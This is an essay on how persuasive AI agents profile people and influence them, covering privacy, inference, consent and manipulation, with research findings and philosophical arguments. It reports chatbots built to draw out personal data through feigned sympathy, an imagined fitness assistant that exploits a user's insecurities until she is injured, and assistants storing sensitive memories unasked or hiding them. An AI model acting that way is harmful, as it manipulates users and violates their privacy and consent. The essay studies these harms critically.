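# Privacy, consent and manipulation in AI agents that learn about people to influence them

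## What a persuasive agent is and how it works

A persuasive agent is software that learns about a person and acts to change what that person believes, chooses or does. It keeps a record of each person and adjusts its messages to fit. A person's profile is everything the agent holds about them, both stored facts and conclusions drawn from those facts. The operator is the company, government or group that deploys the agent and sets its goal, such as a sale, a vote, a finished course of treatment or a lower energy bill.

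Suppose a city offers its residents a household agent, an AI assistant meant to lower their emissions. One resident connects it to her smart meter and calendar, and she chats with it most evenings, about recipes and train times as often as about energy. Within a month, the agent has inferred several things she never told it. Her heating runs for two hours after she leaves for work. She asks about prices and hardly ever about the climate, so saving money probably motivates her more than cutting carbon. She flies to see her mother every six weeks, and her messages become short and anxious in the days before each trip.

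The agent then has to decide what to say. On heating, it tells her what those two hours cost her each month. On food, it doesn't mention meat and suggests a lentil dish on the evening when she usually wants something quick. Deciding what to say about flights is harder. It could send her the night-train timetable, or it could wait for one of her anxious evenings and remark that her mother might prefer one long visit in the summer.

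### The loop

An agent of this kind repeats five steps, and each raises an ethical question of its own.

1. Collect. The agent takes in meter readings, calendar entries and the text of conversations. Some of this the resident supplied for another purpose, such as planning dinner, and it is unclear whether her permission stretches to the new one.
2. Infer. From those records the agent draws conclusions about her routines, her worries and the appeals she responds to. She can hardly object to a conclusion she does not know about, and it may be wrong.
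3. Choose a message. The agent settles on content, wording, timing and tone. It may give her reasons she can weigh, or it may look for a way round her judgement.
4. Observe the response. She turns the heating down or leaves it alone, replies or stays silent. Every message therefore doubles as a small experiment on her, and someone who agreed to receive advice may not have agreed to that.
5. Update. The agent revises the profile and does more of what worked. The operator decides what "worked" means, and a count of kilowatt-hours saved contains no information about how the saving came about.

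Researchers have already built something close to the household agent. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 233 students in Beijing dormitories over the winter of 2024–25. Each day the students copied their electricity and hot-water readings from the university's billing platform into a chat on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. They also answered a survey covering their attitudes, living budget and gender. The agent kept a structured summary of each student based on this information and updated it every week. To choose advice, it searched a library drawn from 3,219 public documents on saving energy and water, had a language model add further ideas, and kept the suggestions that looked feasible, relevant and likely to save the most. Each weekly message contained a usage report, a suggestion, an everyday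 scene in which to act on it, and an estimate of the saving in familiar terms. The agent then used the student's new readings and comments to shape the following week's message.

In this trial, only the profile was updated. The language model and its instructions stayed fixed. Other systems use reinforcement learning, in which the software adjusts its own rule for choosing messages according to the results. This is more worrying because nobody writes the new rule. As a further safeguard, a researcher in the Beijing trial checked every personalised suggestion before it went out. This was manageable with 78 recipients and five weekly rounds, but would not be for an operator with a million customers.

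Students who received the personalised messages used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room per day than students who received a plain text report. They cut their consumption by 32.4 per cent from its earlier level, compared with 14.1 per cent for the plain-report group. The hot-water result was in the same direction but too imprecise to rely on. So the whole loop can work and change metered behaviour, at least among paid volunteers over five weeks. It is unclear how much the tailoring contributed, because the comparison groups received usage reports with no suggestions, and a single tip sheet for everyone might have produced some of the same saving.

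### Automated Influence

Persuasive agents belong to a wider family that includes search rankings, newsfeeds, recommendation systems and online advertising. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) call this family Automated Influence. They define it as using AI to collect, integrate and analyse people's data, and then to target interventions based on that analysis, with the intention of shaping behaviour "for exogenous or endogenous ends". Endogenous ends are the user's own interests, and exogenous ends are somebody else's. Most systems serve both at once, as when a platform holds a user's attention with things she enjoys so that it can show her more advertisements.

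On this account, a person's behaviour depends at a minimum on what she believes, what she wants and which options she has, and Automated Influence can change any of the three. The household agent could change the resident's beliefs by telling her how much carbon a flight emits, or her wants by describing the lentil dish so that she fancies it. It could also change her options by listing the night train first and moving the flights to a second screen, without changing her beliefs about flying or her wish to see her mother.

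Benn and Lazar separate two forms of targeting. Matching pairs people with products, services or content that may appeal to them. It involves sorting the "persuadables" from people who would act anyway, people who never will, and people whom a message would put off. Tailoring changes the message to suit the kind of persuasion each person seems susceptible to. The household agent is matching when it works out which residents own an old boiler and tells them about a heat-pump grant, and tailoring when it describes the grant to one of them as a saving and to another as something the neighbours have already done. A resident who learned of the matching might not mind, since she does own an old boiler. But tailoring relies on a theory of what persuades her, which she may never have meant to reveal.

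### Basic terms

Persuasion, broadly defined, is any deliberate attempt to change what someone thinks, feels or does. Philosophers often prefer a narrower definition. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) use "rational persuasion" for influence that appeals to a person's reason, for instance by offering reasons, and they regard it as generally unproblematic. A message giving the cost of two wasted hours of heating is rational persuasion, provided the figure is right.

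*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) follows Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein in defining a nudge as a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes behaviour without removing any options or significantly changing economic incentives. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. The household agent nudges the resident if it pre-fills the heating schedule with an earlier switch-off time that the resident can change back.

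Manipulation is influence that undermines or gets round a person's own decision-making. It threatens autonomy, a person's ability to set their own goals and decide by their own reasons. Theorists disagree about what manipulation requires, including whether the influence has to be hidden. They argue about cases like an agent holding back a remark about a user's mother until an evening when the user is anxious.

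Consent is permission from someone who understands what she is agreeing to and is free to refuse. Privacy concerns who may learn what about a person and how that information may be shared. In one tradition, privacy depends on a person's control over facts about herself. In another, known as contextual integrity, it depends on whether information is passed on according to the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. For example, the resident may tell her doctor things that she would not expect to reach the city's energy office.

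### From persuasive computers to assistants with memory

The study of software designed to change people dates from the late 1990s, when the Stanford researcher BJ Fogg called it "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies". *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defines a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that changes a person's attitudes or behaviour. Fogg reasoned that machines have no intentions of their own, so the intent to persuade must come from the people who design the technology, those who give it to others, or those who adopt it to change themselves. The household agent can carry all three kinds of intent, from its developers, the city, and a resident who signed up because she wants smaller bills, and these may conflict.

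Researchers listed conservation as a promising use of persuasive technology from the start. One of Fogg's examples was a recycling system that weighs an organisation's waste paper, works out how many trees the effort has saved, shows a picture of a growing tree and thanks each contributor aloud. The system responds to what people do, but it needs no profile of them and would thank everyone in the same way. Fogg also raised ethical concerns, noting that a system that checks whether restaurant staff wash their hands benefits diners, while the employees lose privacy and trust. His main remedy was to teach people to recognise when a machine was using a persuasive technique.

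Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology* traces one of the first calls to examine the field's ethics to Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander in 1999. They proposed that designers should treat users' privacy with at least as much respect as their own, never misinform, and never try to persuade anyone of something the designers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. Designers should also disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. This exception is broad. A city could claim it whenever it believed that its climate target was ethical and that residents would resist a tactic if they knew about it.

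Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued in 1999 that firms exploit mental shortcuts common to most buyers, such as reading $9.99 as nearer to nine dollars than ten. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) called this "nudging for profit" and argued that digital trade would let firms go further and find each individual's weaknesses. Advertisers had mostly matched products to people, but researchers were learning to fit the pitch to the person as well. The same toothpaste could be described as a "best selling" brand to a shopper who follows the crowd, and as available only "while supplies last" to one who fears missing out. Calo called this combination of a salesperson's attention to the individual customer and the reach of mass marketing "the systemization of the personal". He conceded that his account was partly speculative, and in 2021 Benn and Lazar still found little public information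 on how widely firms used the technique.

Yeung used the term "hypernudge" for influence that adapts over time. A speed hump is a crude nudge that slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps, by contrast, adapts to each driver. She is free to ignore its directions, but when she misses a turning, it recalculates the route from her new position and live traffic data. Yeung described three flows of information that keep a hypernudge current. The person's own behaviour changes the choices she sees next. Her data also goes to the system's designer, who can store it and use it for other purposes. Patterns across the whole population change what each member sees. For the resident, this means that a tip she ignores today affects tomorrow's tip, that the city learns from her lack of response, and that a phrase that worked on her neighbours may soon be used on her.

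Language models changed both how automated systems learn about people and how they tailor advice. In earlier systems, researchers had to specify in advance which kinds of user and situation the software should recognise, and which advice went with each. Li and colleagues point out that a language model can work from a description of someone's circumstances in ordinary words and write advice to suit. It also takes in more information, because people talk to it. Gabriel and colleagues expect assistants to accumulate preferences and personal facts as users disclose them, and warn that the resulting familiarity may make users trust the assistant more. Memory, the storing of facts from past conversations for use in later ones, allows an assistant to build a profile of the user across separate chats.

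Energy companies and technology firms already offer parts of the household agent. Eurelectric's *Aelec* (2026) describes an assistant in the app of the Spanish utility Iberdrola that predicts a home's consumption and automatically shifts it to cheaper, lower-emission hours. This feature changes when electricity is used and involves little persuasion. Google's *Introducing Electric Saul* presents an adviser for Australian households, built on its Gemini models, that tailors its guidance to the home, vehicle, location, appliances and energy goals. These are mostly facts about the house. In *Understanding AI in the energy sector*, the British regulator Ofgem says smart meters might enable AI to track a customer's energy use and offer personalised plans.

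### Other operators, other goals

The five steps are not specific to emissions. Another operator could follow them and change only the goal and the data, as these invented cases illustrate.

| Operator | Collects | Infers | Says | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Purchases, searches, time spent on each page | She buys on impulse when tired | "Two left", at eleven at night | A sale |
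| Political campaign | Voter file, survey answers, chats about local news | She is wavering, and crime worries her | A message about burglaries on her street | A vote, or an abstention |
| Clinic | Prescriptions, missed appointments, sleep data | She skips doses when her routine breaks | A reminder on the first morning of a trip | Doses taken |

Companies have run at least part of the loop for years. Calo recounts how the American retailer Target used purchase histories to work out which customers were pregnant, then apparently sent them advertisements for baby goods hidden among other advertisements. According to *Online Manipulation* (2019), journalists discovered that Facebook allowed advertisers to reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure", and the ride-hailing company Uber explored ways to influence its drivers as well as its passengers.

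A persuasive agent can harm its users even if its stated purpose is to improve their health. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant whose developers trained it to maximise engagement. It doesn't mention the risks of excessive exercise, and it exploits the user's worries about her body with a pop-up urging her to keep going so that she is "date ready". She trains until she injures herself.

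## How an agent comes to know a person

The fitness assistant that Gabriel and colleagues imagine must learn of its user's worries about her body before it can exploit them. She may mention them when she asks for a training plan. The assistant may draw them out by repeatedly asking how she feels about her progress. Or it may infer them from how often she logs her weight, even if she never mentions them. A persuasive agent can use all three routes, and because everything happens in one chat window, the user may not be able to tell which one produced a given entry in her profile.

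### What people volunteer

People tell assistants a lot about themselves without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model sorted their 179,057 conversations and found personal health information in 21 per cent of them. An assistant with memory can use this information months later.

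In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had kept about 80 regular users. The users had obtained their histories through their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and then donated them for research. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of the users. In the conversations that produced these memories, about one message in eleven led to one.

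Only 84 of these entries, or 4 per cent, followed a message containing a word such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without being asked. A keyword search will miss unusually phrased requests, but Zaman and Hoque, who allowed for misspellings and searched in four languages, also found that over 95 per cent of entries were automatic.

Of the 2,050 entries, 28 per cent held personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7 per cent fell into the categories it protects most strictly, usually health. Fifty-two per cent held psychological content, meaning something about what the user wanted, planned, felt or believed. One example records a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire. This is probably the most useful part of a profile for persuasion, since it suggests which appeals will work.

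OpenAI's stated policy lets ChatGPT save useful details without being asked, so the 96 per cent of entries saved that way do not breach it. But the company also said it had trained the system not to store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly requested it. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7 per cent) were sensitive, and users had requested only 84 entries of any kind. Even if all 84 were sensitive, about 60 sensitive entries were saved without a request. The exact number is uncertain because GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, labelled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on these legal categories.

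The sample is also narrow. Dash and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a site where people take part in paid studies, and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations. Nearly three quarters of the participants were men, and almost all lived in the United States or Europe. The finding about automatic saving is fairly secure because it closely matches the result from Zaman and Hoque's much larger group, but the percentages for content are less certain.

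Saving a remark can also change its meaning. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits, as if a question about one bad week of sleep were saved as "has insomnia". OpenAI's newer memory, announced in 2026 as "dreaming", goes further. A background process combines what it learns from many conversations into an overall picture of the user, which may make it harder to trace any one statement to the message behind it.

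Users who check what an assistant has stored about them may not see everything. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented users with unusual personal details and mentioned those details in ordinary conversation with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. The details were so unusual that an agent that later produced one had almost certainly stored it from that user's conversations. On average, the memory that users could inspect showed about 20 per cent fewer attributes than the agents had stored.

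Designers can limit what an agent records about a user. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, found that some systems keep what the user said, while others also keep what the system concluded about the user. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant at the strict end of this range. A checking component adds a statement to the profile only if it has fairly high confidence that the user either stated a long-term personal fact explicitly or asked for one to be saved. For example, the assistant adds a usual budget of forty dollars to the profile, but uses a sixty-dollar limit for tonight just for that task. A household agent built this way would remember that the resident flies to see her mother if she said so, but would not record that she seemed anxious about it.

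### What the agent draws out

Unlike a smart meter, a chatbot can ask follow-up questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) pointed to this as an advantage of conversation over essays or social media posts, since the chatbot can steer towards missing information about the person.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, measured how much personal information a chatbot can get by asking. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve bots, each of which paired one of three open language models with one of four strategies. People could talk about whatever they liked. The researchers told them beforehand only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot, and explained its real purpose afterwards.

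The benign bot had no instructions to collect personal information. The direct bot openly asked for it throughout the conversation. The user-benefit bot dealt with the person's request first and then asked. The reciprocal bot did the same but with sympathy. It acknowledged the person's feelings, told short stories about other people in similar situations, and assured the person of confidentiality.

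The direct and user-benefit bots collected the most data, in similar amounts. The reciprocal bot collected less than either but clearly more than the benign bot, to which most people disclosed almost nothing. However, the two bots that collected the most data also received the most false information. The researchers checked details that some participants had mentioned, such as age or country, against Prolific's records and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit bot, four to the reciprocal bot and three to the benign one.

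Participants also saw the reciprocal bot as the least risky of the three that sought data, and trusted it about as much as the benign bot. All three asked for personal information about equally often, so the difference seems to lie in how well the questions fitted the conversation. One person who told the user-benefit bot that she was thinking of changing jobs expected it to ask about her skills, but it asked for her name and age. Users of the reciprocal bot said its questions followed from what they had just told it, and one compared the exchange to messaging a friend. People showed discomfort in 34 per cent of conversations with the direct bot and 19 per cent of those with the user-benefit bot. The researchers found no discomfort with the reciprocal bot's questions, although a few people thought its stories were inauthentic.

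People apparently judge the risk of a question partly by whether it makes sense at that point in the conversation. This is reasonable with a friend or a doctor, but people can't tell from a question's timing where their answer will go. The household agent could ask how the resident's mother is doing before asking how often she flies, which would make the second question sound like concern.

Zhan and colleagues also tried a form that offered a more personalised chat in exchange for details. Only 24 per cent of people disclosed anything on it, compared with more than 90 per cent with the bots that sought data. Participants were paid to take part, which may have made them readier to answer in every condition. This is less of a problem for the comparison between strategies, because the researchers assigned participants to bots at random.

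An agent can also draw people out without being told to. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from an anonymised US census record, and put each through 80 sessions with a support agent. The agent's instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged learning about the user. Notes accumulated in both conditions of the study, but the agent could consult its notes from earlier sessions in only one. By the later sessions, a model reading the notes could correctly infer more about users in that condition.

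The agent's replies caused the difference, since users' opening messages were equally revealing with and without memory. Of the replies from agents with memory, 38 per cent mentioned something from an earlier session, often as an assumption, and users then confirmed it or left it unchallenged. In the turns that followed, 18.5 per cent of user messages revealed the exact value of an attribute, compared with 12.1 per cent without memory. For instance, the household agent might offer to warm the house by five because the resident is on early shifts. If she replies that half past four would be better because she has to open the ward, the agent has a good idea of her job.

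This process reinforces itself. When the researchers removed the agent's mentions of an attribute, later disclosures fell by about twice as much as expected from the effect on the next message alone. Evidence from real people is still limited. In a pilot with eight participants, the agent inferred more new attributes about every participant when its memory was on, even though the researchers had told participants not to state any.

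### From messages to conclusions

An agent can infer things about a person that the person has never said. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer attributes such as location, income, age and sex from text that did not state them. More recent systems make such inferences continuously and store them.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into two hops. Suppose a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. The first hop extracts from her message the fact that she wants to take sick leave. Companies usually call such a fact a memory. The second hop uses general knowledge about workplaces and illness to infer things she didn't state about her seniority, her relationship with her manager and her health.

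*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed design for such a system. Its general user model takes in screenshots, notifications or emails and produces plain English statements about the user, called propositions. Monteiro and colleagues adapted it to chat histories. In the household agent, the model would work roughly as follows.

1. The system turns raw input into short factual records, or observations. It notes that the resident searched for flights on Friday, and that she wrote "hope Mum's eating properly".
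2. A privacy check considers what kind of information this is, whom it concerns and whether the user would expect the system to receive it. The check is meant to discard things like banking passwords.
3. A language model writes an explanation of how the observations bear on the user, and then a proposition: "The resident is worried about her mother's health."
4. The model attaches a confidence score from 1 to 10 and estimates how quickly the proposition will go out of date. A worry about this Friday's flight fades sooner than a job or a family tie.
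5. The system searches its existing propositions for related ones, giving less weight to stale entries, and sorts them into identical, similar and unrelated.
6. The model compares the old and new propositions with the evidence for each, rewrites them and gives them new scores.

In the researchers' example, the model inferred with full confidence from a wedding invitation on the user's screen that he was invited to a friend's wedding. It also guessed that he needed to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assistant built on the model then found him a rental shop within his budget.

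Revision can quickly raise the system's confidence beyond what the evidence supports. The system noted that the same user looked at ice-cream recipes while writing, and later that he had sent some to a colleague during a meeting. It rated its confidence in each proposition at 6 out of 10. The revised version described him as regularly distracted by ice-cream recipes, and the system rated its confidence in that at 10.

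The language model writes these scores in response to instructions, just as it writes the propositions, rather than calculating them statistically. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) prints one set of instructions for extracting attributes from conversations. The model should give 0.9 or more to anything explicit or very clear, 0.6 to 0.89 to clear implications, 0.3 to 0.59 to weak ones, and 0.1 to 0.29 to guesses that are "very speculative but plausible". It should also extract as many distinct attributes as possible, so the profile includes speculation by design, with low scores. If a program later uses the profile but ignores the scores, it will treat guesses as facts.

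### What a clue is worth

Shaikh and colleagues loosely compare their revision step to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for changing a probability based on evidence. Under this rule, a conclusion can still be more likely wrong than right even when a strong clue supports it.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the city's residents are caring for a seriously ill parent. The agent notices that one resident flies regularly to the same city and sends anxious messages beforehand. Suppose also that this pattern is 12 times likelier among carers than among everyone else. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the clue by that ratio:

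(5 / 95) × 12 ≈ 0.63

Odds of 0.63 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.63 / 1.63, or about 39 per cent.

Counting people gives the same result. Of 2,000 residents, 100 are carers and 1,900 are not. If 60 per cent of the carers and 5 per cent of the others show the pattern, that makes 60 carers and 95 others. So only 60 of the 155 residents who show the pattern, or 39 per cent, are carers. Carers are so rare that 5 per cent of the other residents outnumber 60 per cent of the carers.

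The operator may still find the inference worth acting on, because these 155 people are almost eight times as likely to be carers as residents picked at random. But if it sent them all a message written for carers, 95 would receive one based on a false belief about their family.

A further clue of equal strength would raise the probability from 39 to about 88 per cent if it were independent of the first, but often it isn't. Someone who hates flying would also send anxious messages before each trip, and would probably look up train times too. An agent that counts these as two separate signs of a sick parent will become too confident. It will also become too confident if it finds its own earlier guess in its notes and treats it as new evidence.

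### How often the conclusions are right

Shaikh and colleagues tested their system on 200 emails from each of 18 people, who then judged its propositions about them. The participants rated 76 per cent of the propositions as accurate, including low-confidence guesses, and all of those given maximum confidence. The researchers also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, while a version that revised its propositions without searching for related older ones scored 0.36, although its accuracy was nearly the same. The search step therefore did little to improve the propositions' accuracy, but it made the confidence scores much better at separating accurate propositions from inaccurate ones. An operator can use those scores to act only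 on the reliable part of a profile.

Monteiro and colleagues got a similar figure from ChatGPT histories. Eighteen users rated 77 per cent of 215 inferences about themselves as accurate and 7 per cent as neither accurate nor inaccurate, which leaves about 16 per cent wrong. The users had picked about half of these inferences because they stood out, and the system had picked the rest because they were sensitive, so they were not typical.

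Ratings of this kind probably make the system look more accurate than it is, since people accept statements that would fit almost anyone. One participant in the email study marked as correct the proposition that he or she was aware that investments can lose money. Another praised the system by recommending it as a replacement for zodiac signs.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, avoided this problem by starting with attributes they already knew. They took 240 profiles from a US national health survey, each with 21 attributes, and had Anthropic's model Claude play each person in a conversation with a support chatbot. They instructed Claude to treat personal information as private by default. A different model then read each transcript and guessed the attributes. On average it found evidence for nine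 of the 21, and its first guess at these was right 76.5 per cent of the time. It therefore guessed about seven attributes correctly per conversation, or eight and a half if allowed three guesses at each.

In the most extreme case, the model correctly guessed 15 of the 21 attributes within three tries each, 11 of them on the first try. The profile described a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree and a child at home, who worked in a hospital diagnosing and treating patients. She had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling within the past year but had since stopped.

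Accuracy varied widely between attributes.

| Attribute | Conversations with a guess (of 240) | First guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 234 | 94.9% |
| Marital status | 107 | 93.5% |
| Age | 113 | 86.7% |
| Occupation | 108 | 64.8% |
| Level of education | 67 | 58.2% |
| How often depressed | 152 | 50.7% |
| How often supported by others | 164 | 39.6% |

The model did well on facts people tend to mention plainly and poorly on matters of degree. It was wrong more often than right about how much support a person had, which an agent would look for before appealing to that person's loneliness.

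The conversations in this study were synthetic. When Wang and colleagues applied the same method to transcripts of real counselling sessions, the model found evidence of a mental health condition in 58 per cent of them, compared with 98 per cent of the synthetic conversations. It found evidence of age in 88 per cent of the real transcripts and 47 per cent of the synthetic ones. The study therefore probably overstates how much a real conversation reveals about mental health and understates how much it reveals about who the person is. The three-guess figures also need care, because one of the 21 attributes was a distress rating with only three levels, so three guesses would almost always include the right one.

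Personality is harder to infer than age or marital status, and the results depend heavily on the material. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences to compare three language models' judgements with questionnaires the interviewees had filled in. It concluded that the models of the time were still limited at this task. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reviews two other efforts. A system trained on more than three million job-interview transcripts produced personality scores with an average correlation of only 0.37 with the measured traits. Agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their answers to other questions with 85 per cent accuracy, and their personality scores almost exactly. A household assistant might accumulate far more than two hours of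 conversation in a winter, but unlike those interviews, the conversations would not be planned to cover the resident's whole life.

Many errors come from text that reaches the system through the user but isn't about her. In the email study, a phishing message led the system to infer that one participant had interests that came from the scammer's story. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, a man who had pasted in a job advertisement found one of its details in his profile, and another user found that the system had recorded a single request as a habit. ChatGPT's saved memories contain similar errors. Dash and colleagues describe a user who asked for bands like Nirvana, after which ChatGPT saved the entry "User likes Nirvana." When GPT-4o compared the memories with the conversations behind them, it rated 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported, although the support for some may have been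 in an uploaded file that it could not see.

More conversation does not reliably correct such errors. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, users often left a wrong assumption uncorrected, and the agent recorded it and repeated it later. Correcting the mistake requires the user to reveal the truth, but refusing to discuss the subject may be no safer. When the researchers told simulated users not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than those who had it. After a refusal, the model tended to guess that the user was uninsured, even when the user had insurance.

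## Why inferred information is a privacy problem

If an agent wrongly concludes that someone has no health insurance, she has an obvious complaint. Her complaint is harder to state if the conclusion is correct and the agent drew it only from facts she shared willingly. The agent's profile of her now contains something she had chosen to keep to herself, even though nobody opened her post or read her medical file.

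### Harmless facts and a sensitive conclusion

Benn and Lazar describe the usual pattern using four facts about a person. She wouldn't mind others knowing P, Q and R, at least one at a time, but she might reasonably want to keep S private. In their example, P, Q and R concern music, podcasts and browsing, and S is her sexuality. Training a model on many people's records shows that S is more common among people for whom P, Q and R all hold. The operator then applies the model to someone who has revealed P, Q and R but never S, and treats S as probably true of her.

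A household agent might learn that a resident's heating now comes on at three in the morning, that she asks for meals that take five minutes, and that she has stopped asking about weekend trains. From these facts, it might infer that she is depressed.

If P, Q and R lead to S, perhaps the resident should have sole control over them as well. Benn and Lazar doubt that anyone has sole control over an ordinary record merely because it is about them. The resident and the service produced the record of her recipe request together, so the service also has some claim to it. She needs another reason to have sole control, and the link to S might be one.

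Giving her sole control over any fact that is necessary for predicting S would protect hardly anything, because large datasets contain the same information many times over. If the agent didn't have the recipe requests, it could use her shorter messages or her later showers instead. None of these records is necessary, so she would control none of them.

If she instead has sole control over any fact in a set that is sufficient for predicting S, she also has sole control over other residents' records. Those records belong to the set because the model can't infer depression from heating at three in the morning without data on how often the two go together. By the same reasoning, each of the other residents would have sole control over her records, which is impossible because two people can't both have sole control over the same record.

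Limiting the right to facts about the resident does not solve the problem. Almost any fact about a person belongs to some set that predicts something sensitive, so the right would cover almost everything. Many of these facts are also about other people. *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, by Munch and Mainz, discusses cases in which what one person shares reveals personal things about someone else. The resident's mother has never used the household agent, but the resident's remark "hope Mum's eating properly" is evidence about her mother's health.

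Benn and Lazar think the best version of the argument covers only facts that are exclusively about the person and belong to a sufficient set. They consider this version worth exploring but expect it to protect too little, because the records someone creates by using a service are also about that service.

Their case against sole control is convincing, but a person can object to how something is used without having sole control over it. If two flatmates share a kitchen, either can object to the other putting a camera in it. Similarly, the resident might be unable to stop the city keeping her recipe requests but still be entitled to insist that it not search them for signs of depression.

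Benn and Lazar reject this weaker claim too, at least where the complaint is about the inference itself. They see nothing wrong with drawing a well-supported conclusion from facts one legitimately has, although acting on it may be wrong because of the consequences. They consider the objection that people tolerate each other's inferences only because preventing them would restrict freedom of thought, whereas anyone can switch off a predictive model. They reply that if it were wrong for software to draw the inference, it would be at least somewhat wrong for a person to draw it, and they think it isn't wrong for a person.

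This argument is most persuasive for a single conclusion by a single observer. A neighbour who sees the resident's lights on at night may guess that she is unhappy, but he isn't checking every house in the city and keeping a list. Benn and Lazar do object to inference on that wider scale. If any harmless record might help to predict something valuable, companies have a lasting reason to record everything, and people lose the places where nobody is watching them. They conclude that societies should decide collectively how such data is used.

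### Giving up privacy by accident

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user when one of them seemed distressed. It neither told those people nor asked their permission. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Petitioners replied that Radar was collecting and sharing sensitive information about people's mental health, and Samaritans withdrew it for good nine days after the launch.

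Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, use this case to argue that an inference can violate privacy even when the evidence for it is public. They are responding to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1975 that a person can unintentionally waive her right to keep a picture private by leaving it where others can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson agree that people often waive the right by making something public, but argue that people must intend to waive it. On their view, the right still covers anything a person did not realise others could infer and would not have wanted to be public.

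This is the best reply to Benn and Lazar because it avoids the difficulties over P, Q and R. The resident's claim concerns only S, so she can object to the conclusion about her depression even if the city keeps its heating records and her neighbours keep control of theirs.

Mainz defends the opposite view in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2022). Under his "Inference Principle", anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. This rule is easier to follow than Rumbold and Wilson's, since an observer often can't tell what somebody else failed to realise. Their rule also seems to make protection depend on people not knowing what can be inferred about them. If it became common knowledge that meter readings can indicate depression, residents could no longer say they were unaware, but they would still have to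 heat their homes and so produce the readings.

However, the Inference Principle applies only to information obtained legitimately. A chatbot that gets a confession by faking sympathy may not meet this condition. The household agent may not meet it either, since the resident described her evenings to get a recipe. Whether the agent also legitimately obtained evidence about her mood depends on what she agreed to when she answered.

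### Where the information was meant to go

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity describes any flow of information by five parameters: whom the information is about (the subject), who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the rule under which it passes (the transmission principle). *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI agents. Each social setting has norms about which combinations of these parameters are acceptable. A doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist who is treating her, but breaches confidentiality by telling a stranger.

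Suppose the household agent infers that the resident is probably depressed and passes this to a life insurer.

| Parameter | She asks for a recipe | The agent informs the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The resident | The resident |
| Sender | The resident | The agent |
| Recipient | The city's energy assistant | A life insurer |
| Information type | What she can face cooking | Probable depression |
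| Transmission principle | She offers it in return for a suggestion | The city sells it without telling her |

Everything except the subject has changed. An insurer might properly learn about her depression by, for instance, asking about it on an application form. She would then know who was asking and why, and could explain that she had recovered. She has no chance to explain this when the agent supplies the information.

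On this theory, her privacy may suffer before the insurer learns anything. Register and colleagues imagine a doctor who can read minds. Patients normally choose what to tell a doctor, but this one would gain a type of information that doctors don't usually get in that setting. Register and colleagues count this as a loss of privacy even if the doctor tells nobody. An agent that can work out a resident's mood from her heating is in a similar position.

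Under Nissenbaum's approach, a breach of existing norms is a reason to examine the new flow of information, but some breaches are justified. The test is how well the flow serves the purposes of the setting, the interests of the people involved, and wider social and political ends. The sale to the insurer easily fails this test because it saves no energy, may raise her premium, and will lead other residents who hear of it to tell the agent less.

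It is harder to decide whether to warn someone that a resident may be suicidal. Register and colleagues discuss this problem for an AI therapist. Human therapists may break confidentiality when a client is a serious danger to herself or others. An AI therapist that did so too readily would betray clients needlessly, while one that was too reluctant would let some come to harm.

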